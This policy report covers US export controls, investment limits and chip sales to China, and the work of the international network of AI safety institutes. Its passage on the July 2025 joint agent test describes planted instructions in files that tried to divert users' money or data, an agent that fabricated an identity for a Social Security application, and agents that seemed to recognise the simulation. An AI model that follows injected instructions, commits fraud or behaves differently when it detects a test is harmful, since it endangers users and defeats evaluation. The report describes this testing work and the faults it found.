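The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, but it kept three other late Biden measures aimed more narrowly at China. BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and in January 2025 it required foundries to check more carefully whose chips they were producing. A Treasury Department rule limited American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

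| Measure | Effective | Main duties began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and equipment controls | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | In force |
| Investment rule | 2 January 2025 | 2 January 2025 | Program now in statute; wider regulations due by March 2027 |
| Foundry rule | 16 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | In force; tightened in November 2026 |

While these measures stayed in place, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a much more powerful AI chip than Biden had.

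### Why memory matters for AI chips

To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second and give a single user at most 48 tokens a second. At peak speed, its processor could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second. Most of that computing power is wasted unless the chip serves many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each of them.

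High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this bottleneck. Manufacturers stack several memory chips, join them with thousands of vertical connections, and place the stack right beside the processor. Three Nvidia chips show how memory can matter more than computing power for some tasks:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Maximum tokens per second for one user, 70-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
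| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 69 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay just below the limits on computing power that BIS set in October 2023. The chip has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, yet a model running on it can respond to a single user faster. It is far worse for training models, which depends more on computing power.

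BIS concentrated on processors until December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. It then began requiring a license to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, Macau or any other arms-embargoed country if the memory delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of 100 square millimeters reaches this limit at 200 gigabytes per second, and each of the H100's five stacks delivers about 670. According to the law firm Cleary, BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

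Chinese companies such as Huawei could design AI processors, but they bought HBM mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The control therefore threatened China's own AI chips more than its purchases of American ones. BIS did not apply it to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which contains HBM.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) repeated the bureau's earlier concerns about military use and surveillance. It also warned that AI systems relying on high-bandwidth memory could support cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

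### Equipment made outside the United States

BIS also wanted to stop China from building what Chinese leaders call an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry. It restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, according to Cleary. The equipment includes machines that etch patterns into silicon, deposit thin films, clean wafers and measure whether the layers of a chip line up.

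American, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies all make these machines. BIS extended its controls to the foreign machines with two new foreign direct product rules. Such a rule lets BIS control products made entirely abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. One covers a list of advanced machines going to China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a much longer list, but only when the buyer or another party to the deal is one of the chip companies BIS has marked with a "footnote 5" on its Entity List.

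A machine can fall under these rules merely because it contains a chip made with American equipment, and BIS told exporters to presume that every chip was made that way. For example, a South Korean company would need an American license to ship an etching machine to a footnote 5 factory in China, even if it built the machine in South Korea with a Taiwanese chip in the controller and no American parts. According to Mondaq, the new rules affect virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world.

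The controls reach less in practice because BIS exempted many shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, home to the largest foreign equipment makers, but not South Korea. A country could also free its companies from the rule on advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls. The exemptions rewarded governments that restricted their own exports, but treated American allies unequally.

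Foreign goods normally come under American export law when at least 25 percent of their content is American, or 10 percent for some destinations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* notes that BIS also generally dropped this minimum to zero for certain equipment used to make advanced chips.

In a separate final rule on the same day, BIS added 140 companies and other organizations to the Entity List. Most were Chinese, though some were Japanese, South Korean or Singaporean. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* counts 16 entries marked with footnote 5, nine of them new and seven already on the list. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, a license exception still permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions.

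The December controls were the third round of a policy that BIS had started in October 2022. Reuters reported on a draft of the equipment rule in July 2024, months before the election. BIS issued most of the controls as an interim final rule but gave companies little time to adjust. Guidance on suspicious transactions and software keys applied immediately, and the memory and equipment controls applied from 31 December, almost three weeks before Trump took office.

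The Trump administration kept building on these controls. On 25 March 2025, BIS added more Chinese chip, AI and quantum computing organizations to the Entity List. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, a sign that the controls were causing difficulty. The regulations still had a separate category for HBM in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's account of the remote-access rule.

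### The foundry rule

Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC may not know exactly what a customer's chip can do or who will use it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside an AI processor from Huawei, which American rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020. The chip appeared to match one TSMC had made for another Chinese designer, Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

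BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. In the foundry rule, BIS (2025) explained that this was not enough, because some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip that looked harmless, then have a packaging company combine it with other parts into a controlled AI chip. Foundries' contracts might forbid them from examining the design files, and even with a file they might struggle to work out a chip's performance.

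BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof by telling foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometer technology or better was a controlled AI chip for data centers. This technology dates from the mid-2010s, so the presumption also covered processors for phones, cars and ordinary computers. BIS based the presumption on the manufacturing process because a foundry always knows which process it is using.

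A foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in several ways:

- The designer was on BIS's list of approved designers, which included large companies such as Apple and Nvidia from the start.
- The designer was "authorized", a status for companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, without a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself outside those countries and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
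- A packaging company approved by BIS gave the same confirmation.

BIS planned to raise the 30-billion-transistor limit later for chips without HBM. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a high-end phone processor of the time had about 20 billion. Transistor counts could therefore be used to separate most phone chips from the largest AI chips without having to trust the designer.

Authorized status was meant to be a temporary step towards approved status. At first, a designer only had to let the foundry send information about it to BIS. From 13 April 2026, it also had to have applied for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied. A designer that applied on 13 April would have lost authorized status on 10 October 2026 unless BIS approved it before then.

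BIS used the same rule to strengthen the December controls by widening its definition of an advanced memory chip, so that its limits on equipment also covered factories making somewhat less advanced memory. It raised the maximum memory cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometers and lowered the minimum density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. BIS revised these numbers within six weeks, which suggests it had set the December limits too loosely.

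The foundry rule took effect four days before Trump's inauguration, but companies did not have to comply until 31 January 2025, eleven days after it. Trump's officials could have postponed that date but did not.

BIS indirectly weakened the foundry rule in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. It had tied the foundry presumption to that requirement, so that a foundry would need a license to send a presumed AI chip anywhere. Without the requirement, the presumption apparently lost much of its effect outside the places and companies that older controls already covered, and became less of an obstacle to a Chinese designer with a shell company in a country free of those controls.

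### The tightening of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with the remote-access rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new requirement that foundries and packagers get a license if a chip counts as an AI chip and its designer is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement applies wherever the chip is going and no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule.

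The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made the presumption harder to overcome. Foundries and packagers can no longer rely on a transistor count if the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. These countries include Singapore and the four others that BIS added in the same rule. BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

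For example, a Singaporean company might design a security-camera processor with 20 billion transistors and order it from a foundry in Taiwan. Under the 2025 rule, an approved packager could confirm the transistor count, and the presumption would no longer apply. Now BIS must approve the Singaporean company itself, because a company from Singapore cannot become authorized. Without that approval, the foundry needs a license even to send the processors to a customer in Germany.

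The change will also affect companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight single out Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, warned that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle foreign designers' orders quickly. According to the same report, the United States wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

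BIS can't tell from a chip's transistor count who owns the company that designed it, so it had a reason to ask for more information. But a small Singaporean or Israeli company now has to wait for American officials to examine it before a foundry can easily make its chips, even when the chips are clearly too weak to train an advanced model. How much this burdens such companies will depend on how quickly BIS approves designers.

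### Limits on American investment

Export controls do not stop an American investor from giving a Chinese AI company money, contacts and management advice. Biden addressed this in Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, which told the Treasury Department to restrict certain investments in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The resulting rule followed a slower and more open procedure than the other late measures on China. Treasury asked for public comments on its plans in August 2023 and on a proposed rule in mid-2024. It issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, eight days before the election, and put it into effect on 2 January 2025.

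American investors must find out what the Chinese company does and decide for themselves whether the deal is prohibited, must be reported to Treasury within 30 days of completion, or falls outside the rule, because Treasury does not approve investments in advance. The rule covers deals such as share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and new factories. It exempts most publicly traded securities and, under certain conditions, passive stakes in investment funds.

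The limits on semiconductor investments partly follow the export controls. Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that make advanced processors or memory, design chips above the BIS performance limits, or produce certain chipmaking equipment. They must report investments in most other chip design and manufacturing. The rule also bans investment in companies that develop quantum computers.

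For AI, Treasury looked both at a system's purpose and at how many operations its developer used to train it:

| Type of AI system | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| Designed only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
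| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report required, unless prohibited |

The general ban on investment starts at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS chose for its control on model weights. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its weights for each one. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24. On this measure alone, an American could have invested in the developer after the rule took effect, but would have had to notify Treasury.

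In his first trade memorandum, signed on inauguration day, Trump directed the Treasury secretary to review Executive Order 14105 and consider whether to change or replace it. A month later, in an investment policy memorandum, he said he was considering wider restrictions, in areas such as biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and aerospace. The review was meant to find gaps in Biden's policy as well as reasons to repeal it.

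### How Congress put the program into law

Treasury based Biden's investment rule on the president's emergency economic powers, and a national emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year. Trump could therefore have ended the program by revoking Biden's executive order or letting the emergency expire.

Many members of Congress had wanted a law on investment in China since well before the 2024 election. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require reports on investments in sensitive Chinese technology, but the final defense bill that year left the provision out. Congressional leaders put investment restrictions into a spending bill in December 2024, but cut them along with much else after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill, mainly for other reasons.

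Congress succeeded a year later, when it included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The investment act creates a program under the Defense Production Act, so the program no longer depends on a declared emergency.

Congress also expanded the program, which under Biden's rule had applied only to China, Hong Kong and Macau. The statute adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and it extends the covered technologies to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. After investors complained that they had to judge Chinese companies on their own, Congress told Treasury to create a process for giving them nonbinding advice on planned deals. The statute also gives the president new power to impose sanctions on certain Chinese defense and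 surveillance companies.

Treasury has 450 days from the signing, until 13 March 2027, to issue the new regulations, and the 2024 rule applies until they replace it. The statute gives Treasury considerable discretion over definitions and exemptions, so a future administration could run the program loosely. But a president would need another act of Congress to abolish it, a protection that none of Biden's other late measures on AI and China has.

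### The H20

Trump was less consistent about selling finished chips. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, so BIS was extending its December 2024 concern about memory to whole AI chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it no longer expected to use.

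The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant licenses. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

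The administration imposed the restriction by letter and relaxed it by granting licenses. It issued no new regulation, so companies had little warning of either change.

### The H200

In December 2025, after a meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has six to seven times the H20's computing power and 20 percent more memory bandwidth. Biden's officials had treated the H200 as a controlled chip that BIS would normally refuse to license for China.

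BIS put the new policy into a final rule published on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the bureau's presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

The seller still needs a license and must meet several conditions. The rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The seller must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited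 users cannot gain remote access to the chips.

According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test Nvidia's H200 chips before they go to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they enter the United States as imports, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff. The tariff gives the government a share of the sale without taxing exports, which the Constitution forbids.

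Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for permission to sell, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Kessler's view conflicts with part of BIS's reasoning for the December 2024 controls, which was that AI hardware would help China's military whether Chinese companies made it or bought it. Supporters of the sales could answer, as critics of the AI Diffusion Rule had, that buyers denied American chips would look for replacements sooner.

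Chinese officials were more reluctant than American ones to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. The United States approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries did not arrive until August 2026. The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still leaving such sales out of its forecasts.

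Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had just released the remote-access rule, but Nvidia did not link its decision to either event.

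Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At roughly $27,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in quarterly sales would cover about 90,000 chips, which fits the companies' purchases better than the Hong Kong stock. Nvidia therefore cannot have counted most of that stock as sales in that quarter. If the report is right, the stored chips have 12 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to a typical middle-tier country through 2027.

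The limits on H200 sales now seem inconsistent with the remote-access rule. An approved Chinese company could get a license for up to 100,000 H200s of its own, while a foreign data center needs a license to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of 760 H100s. BIS can defend the difference by saying it examines the buyer in both cases. Still, the H200 policy makes it harder to argue that Chinese companies must never have large amounts of American computing power.

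### Why the three measures survived

Effective dates cannot be the main reason Trump's officials kept some controls and relaxed others. They kept the foundry rule, which, like the AI Diffusion Rule, did not bind companies until after the inauguration. They also relaxed the presumption against selling chips like the H200 to China, although BIS had applied it for years. Taking effect before the inauguration may still have helped the memory controls and the investment rule, because exporters and investors had already changed their procedures and Trump's regulatory freeze did not suspend rules in force.

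Congressional action explains even less about why these measures survived Trump's first year back in office. The investment rule had already lasted 11 months under him when he signed the statute, and Congress passed no such law for the memory controls or the foundry rule. The statute matters more for the investment program's future.

Agreement between the parties is the better explanation, but only if it is defined narrowly. Democrats and Republicans both wanted to stop China from building its own advanced chip industry, to catch shell companies, and to keep American money out of Chinese military technology. Trump's officials extended Biden's policy on the first two goals, and Trump signed a law on the third. Many in both parties also opposed selling China powerful AI chips, but export control law left that decision to the executive branch, and Trump allowed the sales.

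Commercial pressure probably helped determine which controls survived. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars by selling finished chips to China, and its chief executive could take his case directly to the president. The HBM controls and the foundry rule fell largely on South Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers, who had less influence in Washington. But American equipment makers also lost Chinese sales under the December rules, so domestic lobbying alone cannot explain the outcome.

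The Senate's version of the defense bill that covered investment included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Negotiators removed it from the final text. A month later, BIS adopted a milder version of the requirement in its conditions for H200 licenses. BIS can change those conditions without Congress's approval.

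## The international network of safety institutes and the nuclear statement with China

Two of the Biden administration's late measures on AI were arrangements with foreign governments. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Four days later, in San Francisco, the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) with eight other countries and the European Union. In mid-2026 the Network still had all ten members, though they had dropped "safety" from its name and Britain had taken over the lead. It is harder to tell how much remains of the nuclear statement.

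### From Seoul to San Francisco

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to reduce their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps they might take, such as exchanging information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together.

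Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Network at the Seoul summit. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) treats the Seoul statement as the Network's founding document and notes that the signatories set no specific goals or procedures. In September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken scheduled the first meeting for 20–21 November (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). They also confirmed Kenya as the last founding member. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join the Network.

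The launch came two weeks after Trump's election, but the idea was six months old and American officials had chosen the date before the vote. They would presumably have held the same meeting if Harris had won.

The members had very unequal resources and powers. CSIS found that most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year, while Britain's had about $65 million. The more established ones employed 20 to 30 people. Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set up an institute. Only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers, and the others could do little more than test, study and advise.

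### What the ten members agreed

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing models;
- shared approaches to interpreting test results;
- help for countries in all regions to take part in AI safety work.

The members began all four statements with "We plan" and qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member promised to test a particular model, share a particular result or act on what it found.

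The members also agreed that assessments of the risks of advanced AI systems should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would dispute any of these qualities, so the list mattered mainly as a starting point for more detailed work.

Governments and foundations announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has produced. They were concerned about fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* breaks down the sum:

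| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in the current fiscal year |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 in 2025 |

These pledges total about $11.3 million counting one year of South Korean and Australian money, or $16.7 million counting all four years of South Korean money. The members did not pool the money. The American share had a broader purpose than the headline suggested, because USAID intended it for safe and responsible AI in poorer partner countries, including research on synthetic content. It was also the least secure pledge. Trump paused foreign aid on his first day back in office and then dismantled USAID, so probably little of the $3.8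 million reached researchers.

### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a pilot test in October and November 2024 to find out whether three governments testing the same model would get the same results. They all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights the company had published, and their staff met every week to compare methods. They used public benchmarks (standard sets of questions) that they admitted were probably too easy to tell the best models apart.

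At first the teams' results differed. On a set of grade-school math problems, Singapore measured 89.9 percent accuracy, almost five points below the British result and more than six below the American one. The teams exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the gap to differences in the length limit on the model's answers and in how their software extracted the final number. For example, if the limit cuts a model off before it states its result, a correct solution counts as wrong. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

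They could not explain away the differences on a reading test the same way. This test includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Institute | Math problems (percent correct) | Reading test (F1 score) | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
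| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The Americans scored the model more than nine points higher than the British because they had spent time improving their instructions. Neither team was wrong, since the Americans came closer to measuring the best the model could do and the British measured roughly what a user would get without special effort. Such a gap would matter a great deal in a test for dangerous abilities, because one government might clear a model that another had found capable of harm.

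The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given the model worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and this became the main subject of their later work.

### What could hold a later government to it

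US AISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, became the Network's first chair. The chair had no defined powers because the members had not yet discussed governance, structure or how often to meet. According to CSIS, all members were equal by default and each joined only the projects it chose.

The Network lacked the usual arrangements that make it harder for a new government to leave an international body. It had no treaty requiring a period of notice, no permanent secretariat to keep the work going, and no common budget that would make a missing contribution obvious. Trump could therefore have left by telling his officials to stop responding to invitations.

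By withdrawing, American officials would still have lost a chance to influence rules that American firms would have to follow. CSIS, in a paper paid for by Microsoft, argued that shared testing practices would mostly affect American companies, since they made nearly all of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Office was due to draft codes of practice for such companies by May 2025 and might draw on the Network's work. The case for staying did not depend on caring about AI safety, and it was at least as likely to persuade Trump's officials as Biden's.

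China was not a member of the Network. TIME reported from the launch that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". Raimondo argued that safety is good for business because it creates trust, which speeds up adoption. Both arguments could appeal to Republicans. If Biden's officials were trying to protect the Network from Trump, they relied on persuasion, and the public record contains no sign of a mechanism to make it difficult for the United States to leave.

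### 2025, mostly without the Americans

Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, had said in December 2024 that he hoped the Network would continue, but the early signs were poor. Three people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the new administration had canceled trips to the February summit in Paris by the institute's staff and other Commerce and Homeland Security officials (*Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance led the delegation and told the summit that "excessive regulation" could hold the industry back. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

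On 10 February, the summit's first day, the Network published its second joint test, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. Members translated questions into several languages, creating 6,000 new prompts, and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers. The grades looked fairly similar across languages, but native speakers who checked them found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on automatic grading could therefore wrongly believe that a model's safeguards worked in a given language.

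The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States only with "input and analysis" on the part about cybersecurity. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants. The two accounts are consistent if the American contribution was small.

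Nine members then ran a much larger test without the United States. This time they tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over several steps. They published the results in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Still others were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a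 list of messages, one of which contained a password.

The agents did badly, with a larger closed-weight model behaving acceptably in 46 percent of tasks on average and a smaller open-weight model in 23 percent. The highest scores in the February test of ordinary conversation had been about 99 percent, though the two exercises used different models and questions.

These numbers make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and on some harmless tasks it also failed if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks properly. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a lack of skill, and a more skilled agent might do better on those tasks while becoming more useful to a fraudster. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once, so a difference of two percentage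 points amounts to about three tasks.

Two of the findings were about testing itself. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 23 and 28 percent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the grading models classified the request as benign. Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One generated a false identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly". An agent that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it, so its test results are a poor guide to real use.

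Britain led a separate strand on hacking skills, testing two open-weight models with the EU's AI Office and Australia and changing one setting at a time. Doubling the text a model could produce on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, yielded almost no additional successes. The testers also found that faults in their own test computers had affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks the models failed. They recommended checking that every task was solvable before counting a failure, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

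The July test showed that the Network could do its most ambitious work without the United States, which had founded it. But the other nine members still had good reason to want the United States back, because most of the companies building the most advanced models were American.

### San Diego and the new name

The United States returned as host in December 2025. US AISI, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), invited the members to San Diego for a meeting alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. The members confirmed there that the Network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that Britain would serve as "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities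 and the pace of AI development.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Most of the points were sensible rules for testing: decide what a test is for before running it, explain the methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the results for errors, state how uncertain they are, and consider other languages and cultures. The open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* included how much information testers should reveal about dangerous abilities and how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it.

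CAISI announced the same results in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which states that CAISI founded the Network in November 2024. Biden's officials were then running the office, which did not get that name until seven months later. The announcement says the United States participates to promote innovation, reflect "American values" and counter "authoritarian influence". It also describes the consensus as close to guidelines that CAISI was already drafting.

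This claim of credit is good evidence that the Network is more likely to last, because an administration has less reason to abandon something it says it created. Trump's officials had scrapped other Biden measures by name and complained about the people who wrote them, but they kept this one and described it as their own.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network, which now abbreviates its name as NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July 2026, during the International Conference on Machine Learning. It had just finished its first best-practice document, on automated tests of language models. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is dated 24 July. The guidance is for "third-party evaluators", organizations that test other developers' AI models for businesses and governments (NAAIMES, 2026).

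The document covers much of what went wrong in the joint tests. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, adjust prompts until they bring out what the model can do, and keep records that help find faults. In 2024 three institutes needed weeks of meetings to learn why their math scores differed, a problem that a company following the guidance should have a better chance of avoiding. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guidelines for such tests, so American methods still shape the Network's work even though Britain coordinates it.

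Three members also published papers on the questions left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's favored openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build weapons or break into computers. The French institute advised testers with little money to start with quick, cheap tests and investigate further only if these find something. The members chose agents as the subject of their next guidance.

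None of this requires developers to test their models or governments to stop dangerous ones. Like its mission statement, the Network's guidance is voluntary.

### Two readings of the new name

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the dropped word, and the change is easy to read as a loss of purpose. In 2024 the members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions" to them, but their later documents concentrate on measuring what AI can do. They had also agreed in San Francisco to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risks. Fifteen months later they listed as an open question whether evaluators should use "risk models", theories of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Without agreement on this, the network might measure abilities very accurately and still be unable to say which results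 are cause for concern.

Dropping "safety" from the Network's name can also be read as a concession by the other members to keep the United States, where most leading developers are based, in the group. Trump's officials had removed the word from the name of their own institute in June 2025 and stayed out of the July test. Six months after renaming their institute, they hosted the meeting where the Network took its new name.

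The evidence for a bargain is circumstantial. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, reports that the calls for a new name came from Britain, and the head of the South Korean institute attributed the change to the rapid progress of AI. Britain may have acted partly to please Washington. It also had its own reasons, having renamed its institute the AI *Security* Institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans dropped "safety" from the name of theirs.

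The Network lost less than its new name suggests, because it had never done much to make AI safer directly. In its first test, under Biden, it measured performance on grade-school math and said it was studying methods, not looking for safety results. British officials in 2025 justified the work by its benefits for trust and adoption, as Raimondo had. The members mostly adjusted the name to fit work they were already doing, and gave up some ambitions they had not yet acted on. Whether that was worth it depends on how much the United States contributes now that it is back. There is little published evidence on this from 2026 beyond the San Diego meeting and the American guidelines.

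### The statement with Xi on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific countries. According to the White House's account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government included the commitment in its own account.

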